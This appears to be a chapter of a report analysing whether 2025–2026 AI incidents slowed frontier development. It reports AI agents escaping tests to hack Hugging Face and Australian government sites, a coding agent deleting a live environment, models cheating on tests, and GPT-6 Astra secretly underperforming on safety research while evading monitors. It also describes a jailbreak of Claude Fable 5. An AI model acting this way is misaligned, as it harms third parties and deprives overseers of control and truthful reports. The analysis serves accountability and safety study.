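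The states want courts to impose penalties and order changes to ChatGPT. Some also ask courts to limit OpenAI's development of self-improving AI models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). If a court agreed, a lawsuit over harm to chatbot users would directly restrict frontier development. The alleged harms are only loosely connected to the proposed limits, though, because a chatbot can encourage a teenager's delusions without being able to improve itself.

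OpenAI will probably argue in court that the people harmed were in crisis long before they used ChatGPT. The argument has some merit, since people in crisis may be more likely to have conversations like theirs. A list of users who talked to ChatGPT and later harmed themselves cannot show how many would have been safe without it. Transcripts are better evidence because they show what the chatbot told a particular person and how that person replied.

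According to Levy, OpenAI has also pointed out that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This is not very reassuring, because a small number of teenagers could still be talking to it for hours, and they are the most exposed to safeguards that weaken over time.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business had a 13-hour outage. A disputed explanation became public only in February 2026, when the Financial Times published accounts from unnamed employees who blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro had been working autonomously when it ran into a problem, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*.

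Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it changes a live system. This time it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the newspaper's report of a second outage at the cloud business entirely false. It also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands.

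The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. If Kiro had not deleted the environment, or if its permissions had been narrower, there would have been no outage. The dispute over whether the person or the tool caused it is therefore about blame. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and employees who dislike the tool may be glad to see it criticised.

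Any tool with too much access can delete a live system, but Amazon's argument leaves open whether some tools are more likely to do so. If, for example, an engineer would make this mistake once in 10,000 tasks and an agent once in 1,000, the same misconfigured permission would be ten times as dangerous when given to the agent. Measuring the difference would require comparing many similar tasks done by people and by agents, and Amazon has most of the relevant records.

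Amazon responded by requiring peer review before anyone gets access to a live system, which should help whether a person or an agent makes the next mistake. It announced no change to how it tests Kiro for destructive actions, which is consistent with its view that the agent was not at fault.

In March 2026, Amazon published another correction, about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it. According to Amazon, its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have. Corey Quinn, who writes a newsletter on Amazon's cloud business, mocked the company for these posts in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026). But Amazon's explanation is more worrying than its tone, because by its account one mistake in each case did more damage than the company's controls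 should have allowed.

The outage did not stop Kiro's growth. Amazon (2026) reported that more than twice as many developers used Kiro in the first quarter of 2026 as in the previous quarter. Growth might have been faster without the bad publicity, which came halfway through the quarter.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) describes a campaign of several steps, and AI had a confirmed part in only one of them.

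| Date | What happened | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a doctored developer tool | The engineer had wanted to install an AI coding tool |
| September | An attacker posing as a project director at a fictitious company offered another engineer a job interview, and the engineer downloaded a malicious "coding test" | None confirmed |
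| 20 October | The attackers used that engineer's computer to take over the computers of two wallet developers | They used one of Binance's internal AI tools |
| 29 October | With stolen credentials, they ran a script that emptied the wallets | None |

The detail about the AI coding tool comes from *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI and letting it write the code. The headline overstates the connection between vibe coding and the hack. An engineer looking for any popular program could have clicked a malicious advertisement, and Binance found that infection and replaced the computer.

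In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the victim's AI was the only new element of the attack. Segal listed the others: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. The argument that these steps didn't require AI is persuasive, but the attackers may have used it anyway. Landymore speculates, for example, that they could have used it to fabricate the personal photos and videos that made the fake recruiter convincing.

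It is also unclear how much the internal tool contributed to the theft. Binance has confirmed that the attackers used it, but not what it did for them or what access it had. The attackers had controlled an engineer's computer since September and might have reached the two developers without the tool. The tool may even have worked as its makers intended while following the attackers' instructions. In that case, evaluating the model would not have prevented the theft, but limits on the tool's access or an alarm for unusual use might have prevented it.

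Binance had an earlier chance to respond in June, when it caught the infection. It replaced the device and changed the credentials, which fixed the immediate fault. But by then the attackers had learned which colleagues worked on the wallets, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Any other steps Binance took to protect that team were not enough, and it lost $6.3 billion to an attack that grew out of the June infection.

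Segal also described why companies may hear about such problems late. An employee who opens a suspicious file during a secret job interview can't report it without admitting to job hunting. Segal had no evidence that this happened at Binance, but the incentive to stay silent exists in any company. A simple remedy would be to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake.

After the theft, Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals. It reopened bitcoin withdrawals within days (Digital Journal, *Binance says resuming withdrawals after major hack*, 2026). On 26 November, it said it had restored withdrawals apart from a few network outages (EconoTimes, *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident*, 2026). Customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion (IBTimes UK, *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack*, 2026).

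*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt its systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. The company also promised to spend more on AI that detects attacks and to run joint projects with leading AI companies. None of these measures restricted AI. Adding more AI may be a sensible response to 57 suspected North Korean threats in one year, but it means an incident involving an AI tool will lead Binance to use more AI.

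### How far the responses reached

| Failure | Weakness exposed | Who forced a response | How long restrictions lasted | Known change in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's posts | Poor review of a change to its instructions | Public criticism | A few days | None |
| Grok's images | No safeguard against a familiar misuse | Several governments | National bans lasted 12 days and about three weeks | None, but the EU is investigating |
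| ChatGPT and self-harm | Tests that missed long conversations | Families, then states | Limits for teenagers have grown since September 2025, while OpenAI relaxed some for adults | New standard tests |
| Kiro | Excessive permissions | Amazon's internal review | Peer review has no announced end | None |
| Binance | Excessive permissions and weak monitoring | The theft itself and customers | Withdrawals resumed in stages over four weeks | None |

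OpenAI's response went furthest beyond the original fault. After the Raine family sued over one boy's conversations about suicide, OpenAI went on to test for emotional dependence and other mental health emergencies. Amazon's response was also slightly broader than the fault, since peer review covers both people and tools. xAI's response to the July 2025 posts was much narrower. The company fixed the code behind them, and six months later it released an image feature that failed an obvious test.

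Outsiders could keep up pressure on some of these companies more easily than on others. Anyone could see Grok's images, and governments could block the chatbot until the images stopped. Families had to discover the ChatGPT conversations and go to court, which is slower, but a company cannot end a lawsuit with a promise. Amazon faced no comparable pressure because few customers were affected, and Binance's customers cared more about their money than about how its AI tools worked.

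Rivals that had no incident of their own seem to have changed little unless a law required it. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025. But it was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so it was not reacting only to OpenAI's problems.

Coding agents provide a better test. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Replit then began separating its customers' development databases from their live ones. Five months later, in December, Amazon's agent Kiro deleted a live environment. The well-publicised incident at Replit was evidently not enough to prevent a similar one, although one lapse cannot show that nobody at Amazon or elsewhere had paid attention.

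Companies that have paid for a safeguard have a reason to want their rivals to need it too, since that reduces their competitive disadvantage. After agreeing to new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in August 2026, Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI answered the eight states by calling for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Such support could help legislators write common rules, but calling for common rules can also be a way to delay changes until every company has to make them.

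None of the four failures appears to have delayed a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the antisemitic posts, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than four months after the Raine family sued. Any slowdown was limited to restrictions on particular features or users.

### What a case report can prove

A single well-documented case can disprove a general claim. Grok 4's launch, for example, shows that a scandal does not always make a developer postpone its next model. A case can also reveal a weakness that nobody had tested for, as the Raine case did for long conversations. But these two cases don't show how often incidents lead to restraint.

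OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens two months before the eight states sued, so their lawsuits could not have caused the launch. The threat of lawsuits could still have contributed. Florida had sued in June, and Meta settled its case the same month that OpenAI launched the teen version. OpenAI had also announced its plans for age prediction almost a year before the launch. All of these could have influenced it, and the public dates are not enough to determine which did.

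Comparing OpenAI with similar developers that had not been sued would help show whether the lawsuits led to its new protections. If the other developers introduced the same protections at the same time, the cause was more likely a new law or a general change in the industry. But they might also have acted because they saw OpenAI in court, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of the lawsuits. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that harmful responses became less common between 2024 and 2025, but newer models might also have handled these conversations better without any lawsuits.

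Early accounts can also get the basic facts wrong. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October named a single engineer's compromised laptop as the suspected cause of the theft and did not mention an AI tool. Four days later, the company reported that several computers had been compromised and described the tool's part in the attack. A researcher who relied on the first article about each incident, as Popchanovska and colleagues generally did, could have recorded the theft as unrelated to AI.

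Like the famous accidents in other industries, these cases are a biased sample. The Kiro outage became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper two months later. Other companies may have handled similar outages better or worse without telling anyone.

Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence than news reports. Plaintiffs can demand internal messages and test results, and question employees under oath about why the company made a change. If OpenAI's records showed that staff had asked for tests of long conversations before August 2025 and managers had refused, that would be much stronger evidence of weak oversight than the lawsuits' allegations. If the tests were already under way by then, there would be less reason to credit the lawsuit for them.

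## Incidents inside AI laboratories in 2026

None of those four failures delayed a frontier model. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI paused part of its training within weeks of an incident in its own research systems. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether incidents slow frontier AI, but it is imperfect because evaluations of a different model gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down while it was still investigating the incident. Later that year, OpenAI cancelled a release and Anthropic delayed training, but neither company named an incident as the cause.

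### Six weeks of warnings

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of them escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were trying to cheat on the test. An internal research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, also took part.

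There had been earlier signs of trouble, which the company described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents communicating through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity crashed an internal service | The security team fixed the flaws it had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
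| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in | OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to the break-in the next day |

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The May warning would have been most useful on 5 July, when the security team had to decide whether it was dealing with a fault in one service or with agents that kept looking for ways out. The team treated the outage as a fault, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

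OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because it has since improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The tests also ran without the safeguards used in customers' versions. In a later OpenAI experiment, using the instructions and software from the public ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

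Most incident reports do not specify which control failed. In this case, the developer identified a warning that did not reach the right people, monitors that did not cover the riskiest tests, and safeguards that it had applied only to products. This is strong evidence that an incident can reveal weak oversight, although nearly all of it comes from the developer.

In May, the non-profit METR, which evaluates AI models, published a report on agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping test environments or hiding what they had done. There is no public record of any of the four companies pausing training over these incidents. The people closest to the technology knew about the failures and had learned to work around them, as happened with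 O-ring damage before the Challenger accident.

### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing that work to resume. It also restricted access to the research model responsible for most of the break-in, and Fortune (2026) later reported that the company had deactivated the model.

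OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold then and restarted on 28 August. If the hold began on the day of the earlier disclosure, it lasted 38 days.

Monitoring may have slowed OpenAI more than the pause did. The company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff are supposed to stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

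If OpenAI's supply of computing power is fixed, monitoring reduces the amount of monitored work it can do by about 17%. Over a year, that would amount to almost nine weeks of such work, more than four times the length of the pause. The real slowdown is probably smaller, because some training steps need no monitoring and OpenAI keeps adding computing power. But monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends, and it uses more as OpenAI monitors more work.

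### Why OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown on 18 August. The first was the incident. The second was preliminary evidence that Astra, which had no part in the incident, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework required a halt at that level.

Accounts differ on which reason mattered more. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the incident prompted the pause. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told journalists that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it also said the incident had underscored how urgent they were. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) likewise reported that the company presented the safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards.

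The order of events suggests that the incident led to the two-week pause and that the framework led to the additional restrictions on Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 18 August, it described the two-week pause as already done. If the pause was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. This isn't proof, because staff may have seen worrying test results a few days before that conclusion.

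OpenAI's later description fits this reading. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems. The statement that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction" is also compatible with this reading, because a company can plan better safeguards for months and still stop training to install them only after an incident.

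Sam Altman gave a third reason in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi. He said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they sometimes pursued aims their developers had not intended. OpenAI may have noticed this partly because the break-in made staff look for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks.

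The incident and the rating may not be separate causes. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported in July that AI safety experts saw the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. If they were right, the framework required a halt about two weeks before OpenAI invoked it. The disagreement is about how to apply OpenAI's definition of Critical, which concerns what a model can do to well-protected targets without human help. The July agents used previously unknown flaws without human direction, which supports the experts' view. But Hugging Face is not a power grid or a bank, and the agents attacked it as a large group that pooled its discoveries, so the break-in is weaker evidence of what one model can do alone. Under the framework, OpenAI decides which interpretation is correct.

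Even without the incident, OpenAI would have had to restrict work on Astra in August if it had interpreted the test results the same way. It is harder to know whether it would have interpreted them that way. A rating of "cannot rule out Critical" involves judgement, and OpenAI would have found a more lenient judgement difficult to defend just after letting its models break into another firm.

### Astra's release and the model that never came out

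On 1 September, 25 days after first saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI confirmed the rating and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. The 2025 version of the framework did not specify safeguards for this level, so the company had to choose them, build them and judge them adequate, mostly within those 25 days. It could build on its existing protections against misuse, which it had improved with each launch since February.

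OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after disclosing its role in the break-in. It restricted only the most advanced cybersecurity abilities, limiting them to a small group of testers and planning to give more access later to people who defend computer systems. The public got the rest of the model, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed".

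OpenAI had not announced a launch date for Astra, so the 44 days do not measure a delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted in August that the planned timing was unclear. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Without the original schedule, however, an outsider cannot tell whether the launch slipped by a few days or by more than a month.

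OpenAI took a more drastic step on 28 September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October and would have been much better than its predecessor at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But it had done badly in alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

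A test result stopped this release, but the July incident may have contributed indirectly. In August, OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed the old standard but failed the new one, then an incident led to stricter evaluation, which stopped a frontier model's release. Outsiders would need the model's results and both standards to confirm this. OpenAI was also under public pressure, because Australia's prime minister had announced five days earlier that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government website.

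Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that no private company should make it. A developer that can cancel a dangerous release can also approve one. In September OpenAI did both within four weeks, and outsiders had to trust its judgement each time.

### The same incidents without a pause

Models from Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, reached systems they should not have. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three unnamed organisations (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An outside testing company had set up the test wrongly and left the model with internet access (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity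 risks*, 2026).

Neither Anthropic nor Meta is known to have paused training as a result. Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That seems inconsistent with the three intrusions Anthropic had reported the month before, though the agents under test may not have had the safeguards it meant. Both companies updated their leading models in the first week of September, the same week OpenAI released Astra.

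Three developers had broadly similar incidents within a few weeks, but only OpenAI paused. Its break-in was probably the most serious. The victim had also detected and disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own role, so OpenAI could not choose when the incident became public. OpenAI also had a rule that required a halt and a model that was close to triggering it, while Anthropic had in February dropped its pledge to pause. Any of these differences could explain why OpenAI paused, and three companies are too few to tell which did. The comparison does show that unauthorised access during testing is not enough by itself to make a developer pause.

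Developers also slowed down in 2026 without an incident, or at least without naming one.

| Step | Reason the developer gave | Kind of slowdown | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public | The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws | Restricted product | Successors also restricted |
| Summer: OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident and early results for Astra | Paused training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
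| August: OpenAI restricts work on Astra | A possible Critical rating | Paused work and delayed release | Until early September for the release |
| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled release | Permanent for that version |
| November: Anthropic postpones pre-training | A higher standard of safety | Delayed training | At least six weeks |

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer restricting a model because of what it could do, before outsiders had seen it do harm. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, to help them find and repair flaws in their own software. The restriction did not stop Anthropic from building better models. On 1 September, the company launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and kept a companion model, Mythos 5.1, for selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the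 key* (2026). OpenAI took much the same approach two days later with its limited release of Astra.

Anthropic's November decision is closer to a real slowdown. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January so that it had time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The reassignment matters because a delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to make models safer, as Li Gan's model of risk ceilings showed.

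*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that, according to Amodei, no specific incident had caused the delay. Many incidents together could still have contributed, and the article noted that reports of models evading human instructions had increased the pressure on developers to slow down. Amodei had also argued in September that capabilities were advancing too quickly for safety work to keep up. Anthropic saw no need to pause in August but had changed its position by November. The incidents or the pace of progress could explain the change, as could OpenAI's earlier decision to slow down. In the race models, a developer risks less by being careful if it expects its rivals to be careful too.

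### Better tests for the last incident

In response to the break-in, OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation and added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

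The decoy test is an improvement because it measures a tendency that OpenAI had previously discovered only when its models attacked someone. But if a model makes no attempt in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and a company may run such a model millions of times. A test based on July's incident is also best at detecting a repeat of it, and OpenAI warned that future incidents might look different.

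OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

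OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks. The company thought that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. It did not find the exact cause, though the gap grew during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released Astra two months earlier, it called the model its most aligned to date, which may have been true on the tests it had run by then.

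The company's monitors mostly missed this behaviour. After the July incident, in which agents did far more than anyone asked, OpenAI had expanded the monitors to look for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. Astra was instead doing less than it could, which leaves no forbidden action to detect. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged at launch that Astra is also harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier models. The company was therefore getting less information from that reasoning while spending more on monitoring.

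The finding also affects what a pause in training can achieve. AI models now do part of the safety research at the companies that build them. If a model quietly does that work badly, a company that pauses to catch up on safety will get less from the time and may overestimate what it has learned. However, OpenAI found and published the problem, and a developer with weaker evaluations might have had the same one without noticing.

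Tests by outsiders give a more favourable picture of OpenAI. In December, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
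| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI had the most serious incident, but its model cheated least. This would be expected if the incident had made OpenAI work harder to prevent cheating, which was one of the main causes of the break-in. But the tracker began in December, so it offers no comparison with OpenAI's models from before July. Google's two results also differ by a factor of almost eight, so a developer's general attitude to safety is a poor explanation for any single score. If other developers had learned from OpenAI's incident, their newest models should also cheat less than their older ones, and Gray Swan will be able to check that as it adds results.

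OpenAI promised to review its work with outside testers after Meta's incident and similar problems in tests of OpenAI's own models. The review is to cover how they agree on the scope of risky tests, when testers get internet access and how they should report incidents. If testers need stronger isolation and more approvals, testing may become slower, and developers would have to allow more time for it or accept fewer tests before each release.

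### Six days inside OpenAI

Independent investigation seems to have been important in changing how other industries tested their products, so it matters how independent the investigation of the break-in was. For weeks, outsiders had little information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, published their own 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

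Three researchers carried out the outside investigation at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. METR took no payment for it (METR, 2026). The researchers studied how the agents had behaved and reasoned, focusing mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had defined this period as the scope of the incident, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

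That scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The outside researchers could therefore check what the agents did, but not why the warning in late May had so little effect or whether the new safeguards were adequate. Those two questions matter most for judging OpenAI's oversight, and the public has only the company's account of them. By contrast, the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the Three Mile Island accident, examined the plant's owner and its regulator as well as the valve that stuck open.

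OpenAI agreed to the investigation voluntarily. Its narrow scope may have been the only option at short notice, and outsiders learned far more from it than they usually do about an AI laboratory. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

### What Australia learned, and when

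The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to review billions of training and evaluation runs, in which it found several more intrusions. In one, on 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an internal agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

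The search worked, but the notification went badly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the Australian agency uses for tips from the public |
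| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Australia therefore learned of the intrusion 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. In those 29 days, OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face and released Astra. Anyone judging in early September whether OpenAI had learned enough to release a Critical model did not know that its agents had also broken into a government's systems.

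OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It said it had wanted to investigate first and give a full account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian side was also slow, as the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email. OpenAI has blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and says its current monitoring would have caught the agent.

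Smalley and Greig report that agents had also affected a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria, and had tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) added another agency on 2 October. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company promised to publish rules for reporting such behaviour.

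The Medicare intrusion came before OpenAI's new safeguards and became public because the company had started looking for such incidents. The disclosures are therefore not evidence that OpenAI's agents got steadily worse over the autumn, although they can give that impression. A developer that searched its records less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to report, so the small number of intrusions that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed is weak evidence that their agents behave better.

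### Release dates and capabilities

The slowdowns of 2026 are hard to find in the release record. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra came out in the same week as updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. Gangwar called the pace "breakneck". By early December, Gray Swan was testing GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI and Anthropic had both replaced their September models within about three months. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra delayed its next version by two months at most.

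AI capabilities also kept rising. OpenAI reported that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Astra also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. In September, after OpenAI's pause, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Amodei was arguing for a slowdown and so had reason to stress the speed, but also had access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

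Releases might have come even faster without the pauses, so this evidence doesn't prove that the pauses had no effect. A two-week pause would also be hard to detect. If a company releases a major model about every 12 weeks, and the interval often varies by three weeks in either direction, an outsider couldn't distinguish a single two-week delay from normal variation and would need several years of releases to detect even a consistent one. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. That is plausible, but the company has an interest in showing that it made a sacrifice, and it has not said how much the requirements delayed any particular model.

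Anthropic's postponement may be easier to trace, because the company announced both the original month and the new one. Its effect will not appear immediately, because a model that Anthropic starts training in January 2027 will reach customers only later that year. Until then, the company can keep improving and releasing models it has already trained.

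## The political record of 2026

If one company slows down alone, its rivals can carry on, so whether incidents slow the whole field depends on limits that several developers share or a government enforces. By early December 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for shared limits, but developers had not agreed on any. The US government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it lifted the order after 18 days.

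### The June order

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

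The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This was a demonstration, and nobody is known to have caused harm with it. Anthropic then tried the same task on other models and found that all of them, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code.

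Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would halt essentially all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not weigh the government's reasons against Anthropic's.

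Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also more often blocks harmless programming requests. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and computing power for testing. These promises are voluntary, but they may matter more in the long run than the 18 days of controls.

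Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs and how easily other people could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak method would score very low on the first criterion.

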